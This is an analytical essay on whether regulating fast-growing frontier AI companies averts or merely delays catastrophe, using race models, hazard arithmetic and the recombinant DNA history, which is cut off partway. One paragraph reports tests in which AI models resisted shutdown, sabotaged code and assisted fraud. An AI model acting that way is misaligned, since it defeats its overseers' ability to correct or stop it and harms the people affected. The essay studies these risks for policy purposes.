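# Can regulating fast-growing AI companies avoid a catastrophe, or only delay it?

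## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

The debate about regulating fast-growing AI companies is about a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also builds AI. Their critics and some of their executives fear that competition will push one of them into releasing something dangerous, or that one will win so completely that nobody can restrain it afterwards. Governments could step in before either happens, but this would prevent or delay some of the good the technology would have done. Judging whether stepping in would prevent a catastrophe or only delay it requires some arithmetic and some history.

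### How fast the companies have grown

Anthropic is the easiest to follow, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its finances. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to the prospectus figures in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It reported $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). An American prospectus must include audited accounts for full years, but part-year figures are usually unaudited, so the 2026 figure is a little less reliable than the earlier ones.

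Companies also quote a "run rate", which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. It is normally unaudited, and each company calculates it in its own way. Anthropic says its run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $5 billion that August (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, 2025). By 31 October 2026 it had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

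OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its sales comes from anonymous sources. One such source put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the same quarter, though the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Anonymously sourced figures can quickly prove wrong. In late September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) relied on unnamed sources for its $70 billion figure. Within two weeks, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) relayed press reports that the September figure was nearer $50 billion and that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November, annual recurring revenue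 was still about $50 billion, flat for two months and behind the company's internal targets, according to unnamed insiders in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

So the growth is enormous but not smooth. Anthropic's slowed too, from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. (Four quarters at 47% would still more than quadruple sales.)

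Capability is harder to put on one scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a rough measure in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He expects that another year or two of the same trend would probably yield what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Engineers at those companies can check the claim about code, but the forecast is an extrapolation, and Amodei's investors gain if it is right.

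### Two catastrophes, and why they pull against each other

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster and spend less on safety because its rivals might. A company that holds a model back for three months of extra testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from a safer world. Debts and contracts add to the pressure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the buildings and equipment around it, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Many of these agreements require payment whether or not the company uses the capacity. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) points out that Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow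 down, and that his company then launched a new model, Opus 5.5, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. That may be hypocrisy, but the theory of race dynamics predicts the same behavior from someone who sincerely wants a slowdown. Game theorists have built formal models of this pressure.

The dangers of releasing a model in haste may include some that Anthropic described to its prospective shareholders. It said that AI models could show "self-preserving behaviours", including attempts to resist being shut down, and that in controlled tests autonomous models had sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Lawyers list many risks in a prospectus because an undisclosed one could lead to a lawsuit, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely any of this is. The tests are better evidence that such behaviour can occur. The catastrophe that people fear is the same behaviour in a far more capable system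 that its makers cannot switch off.

States also race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win at AI. Abiri argues that governments and companies both use this belief, and that when one country races, the other then has a reason to race.

The other catastrophe is about concentration of power. Concentration means that a few actors hold most of a market, or most of the power that a technology gives. The AI market does not yet look settled enough for a monopoly, because the lead reversed within a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar Anthropic earned in 2025. In one week of October 2026, Anthropic took 60.1% of business spending on AI usage, according to data from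 the payments company Ramp, which capture only a slice of such spending.

The worry about power does not depend on market share, though. Amodei describes a government with a fully automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. He adds that companies have captured states before, citing the East India Company. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely hold such systems without checks. Those checks would have to apply to Amodei too, as one of the seven Anthropic co-founders who together control 50.1% of the vote. A separate trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the public shareholders can outvote neither the co-founders nor the trust.

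A remedy for one catastrophe can make the other more likely. Fewer competitors means less of a race, so a government worried about unsafe AI may be tempted to license two or three careful companies, let them merge, or combine them into one national project. Each of these puts more power in fewer hands. A government worried about concentrated power will want to break up the leader or help its rivals, but that creates more competitors, each with a smaller lead and less time for testing. Even a plain safety rule concentrates power somewhat if compliance costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. Anthropic has said that control and capital need to sit in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks. That may be true of the risk from a race, but it would alarm someone who fears unchecked power, especially coming from an AI company.

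The two dangers also share a cause. Much of the urgency in the race comes from the belief that whoever finishes first will be beyond anyone's control. If governments could ensure that any winner would still answer to the courts and its neighbours, there would be less reason to hurry. Few proposals would both keep the winner under control and reduce the urgency.

### Early rules, late enforcement and Collingridge's dilemma

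Early rules, which lawyers call *ex ante*, apply before anyone has proved harm or dominance. For example, a carmaker may have to pass a crash test before it sells a model. Late enforcement, or *ex post*, comes after that proof, as when a court fines a carmaker whose brakes have failed.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why neither early nor late control works well in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

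People can see what a technology does only once it is in use, and it becomes harder to control as they arrange their lives and money around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later control. This is happening in AI. Anthropic had more than 950 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September 2025 and more than 11,900 twelve months later, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, and the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC took part in a $26 billion private sale of shares. All of them, and by now many ordinary shareholders, would lose money if a government halved the company's speed.

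Fast growth makes the dilemma worse because it shortens the time between knowing too little about a technology to regulate it well and finding it too entrenched to control easily. Amodei, who discusses Collingridge by name, says that in 2023 and 2024 his company, Anthropic, expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought the danger was clear, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had exposed serious cybersecurity risks. He now wanted mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he estimated that policy was already at least a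 year behind.

Amodei says that even stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but that lawmakers should not get ahead of themselves. This is uncomfortable because someone could have given the same advice at every earlier stage, and could keep giving it until it is too late to act. He does want governments to lay the foundations for a faster response, which answers part of the worry, but how much depends on how much warning the next danger gives.

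For most technologies, Collingridge's late stage is damaging but survivable. Governments took lead out of petrol decades late, after it had greatly harmed people's health. Either catastrophe here might leave no such stage, because late enforcement requires an enforcer that still exists and is stronger than the offender. If an AI system has killed a large part of humanity, or a company or state has grown too powerful for any court to restrain, proof will not help. Late enforcement can still deal with smaller harms and deter some recklessness, but it cannot be the only defence against harms that remove the enforcer.

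Collingridge thought his dilemma had remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with them. He wanted people to make decisions they could correct later and to keep several technical options open. He preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that rely on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure, because a society that depends on a few large units can't easily change course. The AI industry, with its data centres and decade-long contracts, is growing in the direction he advised against. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes when nobody yet understood a new technology. If so, early rule-makers can learn from the record of earlier technologies even though they know little about the new one.

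### Benefits that nobody has seen yet

The main objection to early rules is that they prevent benefits nobody yet knows about. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The fear is reasonable because blocking a useful product is a less visible mistake than allowing a harmful one, which leaves victims and attracts press coverage. If a rule prevents a medicine from being invented, the people it would have helped never find out, and nobody holds an inquiry.

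Regulators also lack information. Amodei, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that government officials seldom have the knowledge needed to weigh a complicated trade-off. His example comes from his own company, which drew up a voluntary safety framework well before most governments had any rules. He writes that if a developer gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little may well take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. The 95% seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. A company can rewrite its own framework in a month, but a legislature that has made the same mistake may need years to fix it.

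Abiri replies that well-designed rules often speed innovation up, since companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation always slows growth, but it is weaker against the claim about unseen benefits. Much of the research on regulation and innovation, as Abiri acknowledges, concerns environmental rules, and those mostly governed products that people already understood. Abiri also argues that sacrificing safety for speed achieves little because leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. This weakens the promise of lasting dominance, but it also means that a country that slowed down alone could lose its lead within months.

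The strength of the objection depends on the rule. A rule that slows every developer equally delays benefits, which harms people who need them in the meantime, including patients who die before a treatment arrives. A badly aimed rule or an outright ban may prevent some benefits permanently. These losses must be weighed against any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and it is surprisingly easy to be wrong about whether a rule reduces that risk at all.

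### Mere delay and avoidance

A measure counts as avoidance if it lowers the total probability of the catastrophe, and as mere delay if it makes the catastrophe come later but no less likely overall. Mere delay has some value, since everyone alive gets the extra time, but most supporters of regulation hope for much more.

Telling the two apart takes the idea of a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month, or per step of capability, given that none has happened yet. The last condition is why one cannot simply add up the chances. Two dangers of 50% each do not make 100%, because the second matters only in the half of cases that survive the first. What one can add up are the hazards, taken as continuous rates. If H is the accumulated hazard over the whole period, the chance of getting through is exp(−H), and

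total risk = 1 − exp(−H).

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, AI development has to pass through a fixed series of capability steps, after which the danger is over. At full speed, this takes 12 months and carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, so H is 0.693.

Now suppose a government halves the speed of development, and each step to a new level of capability brings a certain chance of disaster, however long developers take to reach it. Development then takes 24 months, but H is still 0.693 and the risk is still 50%, so the policy only delays the risk. After 12 months at half speed, developers have crossed half the steps and the accumulated risk is only 29%, compared with 50% at full speed. A minister could then credit the policy with a large drop in risk, even though half the steps are still to come.

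Suppose instead that researchers use the added time to make each step half as dangerous. H falls to 0.347, and the risk over the whole journey is 29%. The minister's figure was also 29%, but it left part of the journey still to cross. Amodei's September 2026 essay, which Moran quotes, makes a similar argument. He believes that a slowdown of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided the industry "used that time to advance alignment", the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

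A slowdown leaves some sources of danger untouched, such as a reckless developer in another country, or a pandemic that better AI might have helped to contain. If these sources create a further hazard of 1% a month, they add 0.12 to H over 12 months and 0.24 over 24.

| Invented case | Months | Accumulated hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Half speed, steps as dangerous as before | 24 | 0.693 | 50% |
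| Half speed, each step half as dangerous | 24 | 0.347 | 29% |
| Full speed, with outside hazard | 12 | 0.813 | 56% |
| Half speed, steps as dangerous as before, with outside hazard | 24 | 0.933 | 61% |
| Half speed, each step half as dangerous, with outside hazard | 24 | 0.587 | 44% |

With the outside hazard included, a slowdown raises the risk from 56% to 61% if nobody uses it for safety work, and lowers it to 44% if people use it well. The twelve extra months add 0.12 of hazard, so the slowdown reduces the total risk only if safety work takes more than 0.12 off the original 0.693, which means making each step more than about 17% less dangerous.

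The example makes assumptions that may be wrong. Some dangers depend on how much time passes rather than on how many steps developers take. If the threat is that thieves copy a powerful model, every additional month in which they could do so adds to the risk. If all of the original hazard had been of that kind, halving the speed would have doubled H and raised the risk from 50% to 75%, ignoring the outside hazard. The example also assumes that the danger ends once developers have completed the last step. If some hazard persists forever at a steady rate, H grows without limit, the total risk approaches certainty at any speed, and regulation can only change when the catastrophe happens. To avoid a catastrophe, the hazard must therefore fall towards zero at some point, either because people have learned to control these systems or because they have agreed never to build the most dangerous ones.

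The same sum should include the danger of unchecked power. A slowdown that leaves only one licensed developer may lower the hazard from unsafe AI by 0.2 but raise the hazard of a seizure of power by 0.3, which makes the total worse even though the policy worked as intended. Slowing down can help, do nothing or do harm. Nobody has measured the hazard of a real capability step, and published estimates of what a slowdown gains rest on assumptions about it. But for an actual rule or pause, one can often find out how people used the time and what was building up elsewhere meanwhile.

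## Game models of an AI race and the case for safety rules

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They look for an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. With models of an AI race, they can work out when companies that follow their own interest would cut safety, and so when a rule would change what companies do.

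### Why the less careful team wins

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of skill and decides once how much safety to apply, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a team that can't become more skilled can still win by being less careful. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner at 0.4 causes one 60% of the time.

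How far safety falls depends on how much the teams hate to lose. If they regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and every team knows the others' skill, the second-best team has nothing to lose by dropping its safety to zero. The best team can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in skill. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

More teams raise the risk because they shrink the leader's advantage. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the second-best is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

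The risk also rises when teams know about their own or each other's skill. If they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the risk under the same assumptions is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind gains less by cutting safety, because the cut may be unnecessary or useless.

These results all assume that each team chooses once and never reacts to the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, adds market structure to the original game but keeps that assumption. Real companies watch each other for years and change their minds, and models that allow for this lead to different conclusions about information.

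### When a safety rule helps and when it costs something

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a government should step in. In their model, two developers race through a fixed number of rounds. A careful developer pays for safety and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, s. The careless developer also has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If a project takes nine months with full testing and six without, s is 1.5.

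The model calculates which behaviour comes to dominate when developers copy whoever earns more, apart from occasional errors and experiments. It also includes a developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything earned on the way. Two boundaries then matter:

p_r = 1 − 1/s

p_r = 1 − 1/(3s)

Above the lower boundary, developers as a group do better if everyone is careful, but they end up careful only above the higher one. At s = 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78.

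A numerical example explains the gap. In this example, two careful developers share the prize and each earns a return of 1. Two careless developers finish 1.5 times faster, so each earns 1.5p on average, where p is the chance of avoiding disaster. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize and earns 3p on average, while the careful one gets nothing. Carelessness spreads if careless developers earn more on average than careful ones against an even mix of both.

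| Chance of disaster | Both careful, each earns | Both careless, each earns | Careful, against an even mix | Careless, against an even mix | Result at s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.225 | Safety preferred and chosen |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Safety preferred but not chosen |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Risk-taking preferred and chosen |

A safety rule would change nothing in the top row, because carelessness is already a losing strategy. In the middle row, a rule would benefit everyone by raising each developer's return from 0.6 to 1, but nobody will be careful without one. In the bottom row, the same rule would lower each developer's return from 1.2 to 1. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating without knowing which situation applies may backfire.

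That warning is fair, but it doesn't settle what a regulator who doesn't know which case applies should do. Suppose the regulator thinks 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely. Requiring safety yields 1 in either case, while leaving developers alone yields 1.2 or 0.6, an average of 0.9, so the rule is worth having even though it has a 50% chance of being a mistake.

The middle region is also large. Even if skipping safety makes a developer only 10% faster, the region runs from 9% to 70%, because a tiny advantage in speed wins the entire prize. As more teams join, the middle region grows and the region where developers choose safety by themselves disappears. This agrees with Armstrong and his co-authors. A larger field is more likely to include at least one careless developer.

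I would not take the bottom row at face value, though, and neither should a legislator.

The calculation includes only the developers' own earnings, so finishing sooner appears to justify a 20% chance of disaster. Suppose each disaster also does outsiders harm equal to 8.5 times a careful developer's return. Carelessness then stops being worthwhile for society once the chance of disaster passes 5%, instead of 33%. Developers who ignore outsiders still won't choose safety until the chance passes 78%. Han and colleagues tested disasters that also hurt rival developers, and the short-race results held, but their model doesn't include harm to outsiders.

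### What punishment does

In the model, an inspector has a fixed chance each round of catching careless work, and a developer that is caught loses its income for that round. This makes almost no difference in a short race, because the developer still collects the final prize. The results stay the same even if it also loses its income in every later round. A fine based on current sales would have the same weakness against a company that expects to win something much larger. To deter that company, a penalty would have to threaten the prize, for example by blocking the release.

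In a long race, the final prize is too distant to matter, and developers depend on what they earn each round. Inspection works in such a race, but it can enforce safety even when the risk is so low that developers earn less by being safe. In the paper's standard example, two developers share an income of 4 per round and safety costs each of them 1, so two careful developers keep 1 each. If the chance of disaster is only 10% and nobody inspects, two careless developers average 1.8 each. An inspector who catches every careless act makes both developers act safely, which cuts their earnings from 1.8 to 1 each, a loss of 44%.

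Partial inspection can also make developers more careful than is best for them. With a 40% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of being caught, two careless developers would earn about 1.1 each on average, but they end up being careful and earn about 1. Han and colleagues say a government should encourage risk-taking in such a case, though harm to outsiders could easily reverse this advice as well.

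Members of the same group later looked for gentler remedies. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), they found that rewarding careful developers can, in several scenarios, speed up safe development without the over-regulation that punishment risks, though someone has to pay for the rewards. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022) lets developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and punishes only those who sign and then break it. In short races, this led to good outcomes across the scenarios they considered. Signing is voluntary, but the result depends on real sanctions, which a company's promise to itself lacks.

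An AI race can be easier to manage when some developers have more influence than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled a race in which some developers had many more connections than others. This reduced the conflict between private and common interests, and influencing the well-connected minority could shift everyone else. The result is encouraging for an industry with a handful of prominent companies, but it concerns differences in influence and doesn't cover a company that is far ahead and intends to stay there.

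### Two companies that can watch each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race at full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level there is a risk of disaster, which may grow as the company moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

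Pacing in this model means that when two companies are level, they advance exactly as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it. The companies sign no agreement, but each holds back because the other will too and because both would lose everything in a disaster.

Whether this works depends on the hazard of racing, which the authors compress into one number, the constant hazard that would make a race equally unattractive. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are three cases:

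- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The term 1 − g is how much faster companies progress when racing than when pacing. If both companies race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β to its rival's, so the extra profit growth is (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, both are better off racing. But if a company's rival will race regardless, the company loses β whatever it does, and it gives up the full α by slowing down.

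In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, each company gets 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a slight leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then races again, gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing. Both companies would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down first.

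A government would have an easier job in this middle case than in the low-hazard one. It would mainly have to give each company a reason to expect restraint from the other, and then both would want to comply. When the hazard is low, it would have to enforce a slowdown against companies that gain by breaking it. "Low" here means low compared with profits. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their income, so a hazard they would accept may be unacceptable to everyone else.

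Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. A race then barely outruns safety, so the danger and the profit it adds are both small and shrink together. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, then with the same α, β and discount rate, racing remains an equilibrium at g = 0.9 until the slope of that rise reaches just under 4.8. As g approaches 1, this limit falls only to 4.

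The outcome also depends on how far behind safety is at the start. If it is too far behind, waiting for it to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continuing danger, so the companies race forever. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, this happens once safety needs more than about 0.12 units of time to catch up. These units have no fixed length in months, so the figure can't be read as a deadline. But the result gives a reason to act early that is separate from Collingridge's entrenched interests, because companies that would have restrained themselves at the start may no longer do so later.

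### Secrecy and distrust

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a sprint only after it has succeeded. When Fudenberg and Koh add this detection lag to their model, pacing becomes harder to sustain at intermediate hazards. In the same example, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a company that sprints could build a lead big enough to raise its profits by about 84%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works inside a company with access like an employee's, could shorten the lag.

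An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two companies that can stop developing a technology but never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, at least as far as a monopolist would go but no further than a company would go if it always believed its rival was about to stop. A company at that upper limit can safely stop because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

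This can fail if companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. In one example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if noticing takes more than 15 units of time on average. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium because the hazard never falls towards zero.

Distrust does more damage. If each company suspects strongly enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both companies are rational. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. With high trust, two rational companies have only a small chance of racing forever. In the paper's example, where the average delay is two units of time, the trust required is modest. Disaster is certain only if each company puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, and the high-trust case applies above about 17%. These percentages would change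 if the example used different inputs.

Better information doesn't always help either. A company that can quickly verify that its rival has stopped may be tempted to keep going until it has confirmation, and if both companies do this, neither stops. In the example, with trust at about 8%, the companies can stop together when news takes a little over 2.3 units of time to arrive. They can't when the delay is shortened to a moderate length, and they can again only when it falls below about 0.56.

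Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge about rivals raises the risk, while these papers mostly find that such knowledge reduces it. The findings concern different kinds of knowledge. A company that learns a rival is slightly ahead knows how much safety it must sacrifice to win, whereas one that learns promptly that a rival has slowed down can slow down too. By this reasoning, an inspection scheme would be safer if it reported whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace but revealed as little as possible about who was winning.

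At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. Their answers fit the middle case, where both pacing and racing are equilibria, but they fit the low-hazard case almost as well, because a company that intended to race whatever happened would lose nothing by saying the same.

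### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

In the Fudenberg and Koh models, a greater hazard generally encourages restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, with probability π, obtains a safe system worth V. Otherwise disaster strikes and costs each player D. If the loser of the race gets nothing, then

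leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/π, however terrible the disaster. A player that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In it, players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

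With invented figures of I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, players deploy once the system is worth 12.5, though it isn't worth deploying below 37.5. If D rises to 1,000, the second figure becomes 262.5 and the first doesn't move. (The printed proof that the region widens has a reversed sign, but the formulas do give that result.)

The problem gets worse if each player thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. With D at 100, that difference is worth 10 to the player, which cancels the cost of deployment, so it will deploy a system of any value, however small. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A player who reasons this way deploys sooner if it fears a catastrophe more.

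Tan offers two remedies. The first is for a developer to pay a deposit before deployment and lose it if the system proves unsafe or lacks an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to match what society would want, because both players suffer the disaster. In the example, 2D is 200, more than three times the 62.5 at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit that large against human extinction, but argues that smaller ones would still help. The second remedy is for the winner to share the prize. Guaranteeing the loser 40% would be enough in the example, and the required share approaches half as D grows.

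D cancels because the model assumes that if the follower waits, its rival deploys at that moment with the same chance of disaster. If waiting might instead mean that nobody deploys for another year, and researchers used the year to raise π, D would no longer cancel and the prospect of a worse disaster would deter deployment. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its rival to accelerate. That may be true in the last weeks before a deployment, but it rules out by assumption the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh find possible. The model is best read as describing what happens once each side no longer expects the other to hold back, so it supports building trust and inspection well before then.

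### Relaxing the assumptions

The models mostly assume that the players know the risk. Real companies disagree about it, and each acts on the hazard it believes in, even though everyone's outcome depends on the true hazard. In the pacing example, a true hazard of 1.2 would rule out a permanent race between well-informed companies, but if both believed it was 0.4, lasting pacing would be impossible. A rule that forces companies to look for dangers and publish their findings could therefore change behaviour without restricting anything, provided the findings are alarming and the companies believe them.

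The basic problem also appears when the players differ. Armstrong and his co-authors gave them different skills and found that the leader has little room for caution when its lead is narrow and more when it is large. In Tan's model, the players disagree about who is safer, which speeds up the race. With either change there is still a case for safety rules, but no single rule suits every race.

Armstrong's group and Han's both found that more competitors generally mean less safety. *Racing to Ruin* gives an exception, in which the upper limit on the race holds for any number of companies if each instantly sees the others stop. A government that doubts it can provide such visibility might conclude that there should be fewer companies, but these models alone can't justify that, because none of them includes the danger of a winner nobody can restrain.

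The models also make the regulator's job easy. Han's inspector never takes a bribe, never mistakes careful work for careless work, and never favours an established company over a newcomer. The finding that even an honest inspector can over-regulate is therefore robust. A real inspector would need to know how great the danger is and how much speed developers gain by cutting corners, and would have to learn much of this from the companies under inspection.

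No one has checked the models' central numbers against data. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because data on the race are hard to obtain, and the inputs in the other papers are also illustrative. Some of these inputs could be measured. Companies know how long their safety tests take, and outsiders could record how long a model is in internal use before rivals hear of it. But nobody can observe how often a frontier model causes a catastrophe, and the boundaries between the regions depend on that rate.

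The models help least with the question of whether restraint avoids a catastrophe or only delays it, because they largely assume the answer. Han's careful developers never cause a disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that companies that keep pace with safety face no hazard, and that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by studying them, slower companies would mean slower safety research, and pacing would help less than it seems to. It would help more if companies moved staff and computing power from capability to safety as they slowed down.

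## Recombinant DNA and nuclear power: two earlier cases of early control

Supporters of early rules often cite recombinant DNA, because biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 and no disaster followed. Opponents cite American nuclear power, because safety rules multiplied, costs rose sharply and utilities kept burning coal. Enough time has passed in both cases to check the benefits and harms of the restraint, which were only assumptions in the game models.

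### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s, American researchers learned to make it and copy it inside bacteria. Most of them were biochemists, who had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. The fear was that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread.

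At first only a small circle of scientists discussed the danger. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, describes how participants at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to go public. That decision led to a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force. Its signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique.

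Some scientists had already objected that caution would slow research. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned in 1973 that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and lengthen the search for ways to control cancer. He thought researchers who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

The pause also made it hard for researchers to learn how dangerous the experiments were, because the obvious way to find out was to do them. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who wondered how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

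Kourilsky was one of the scientists who met with lawyers, doctors and journalists at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They replaced the pause with containment for most experiments. They called for containment to be built into the design of every experiment and to match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants knew that their first estimates would be largely intuitive, and *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that they expected to re-examine the containment levels as knowledge grew.

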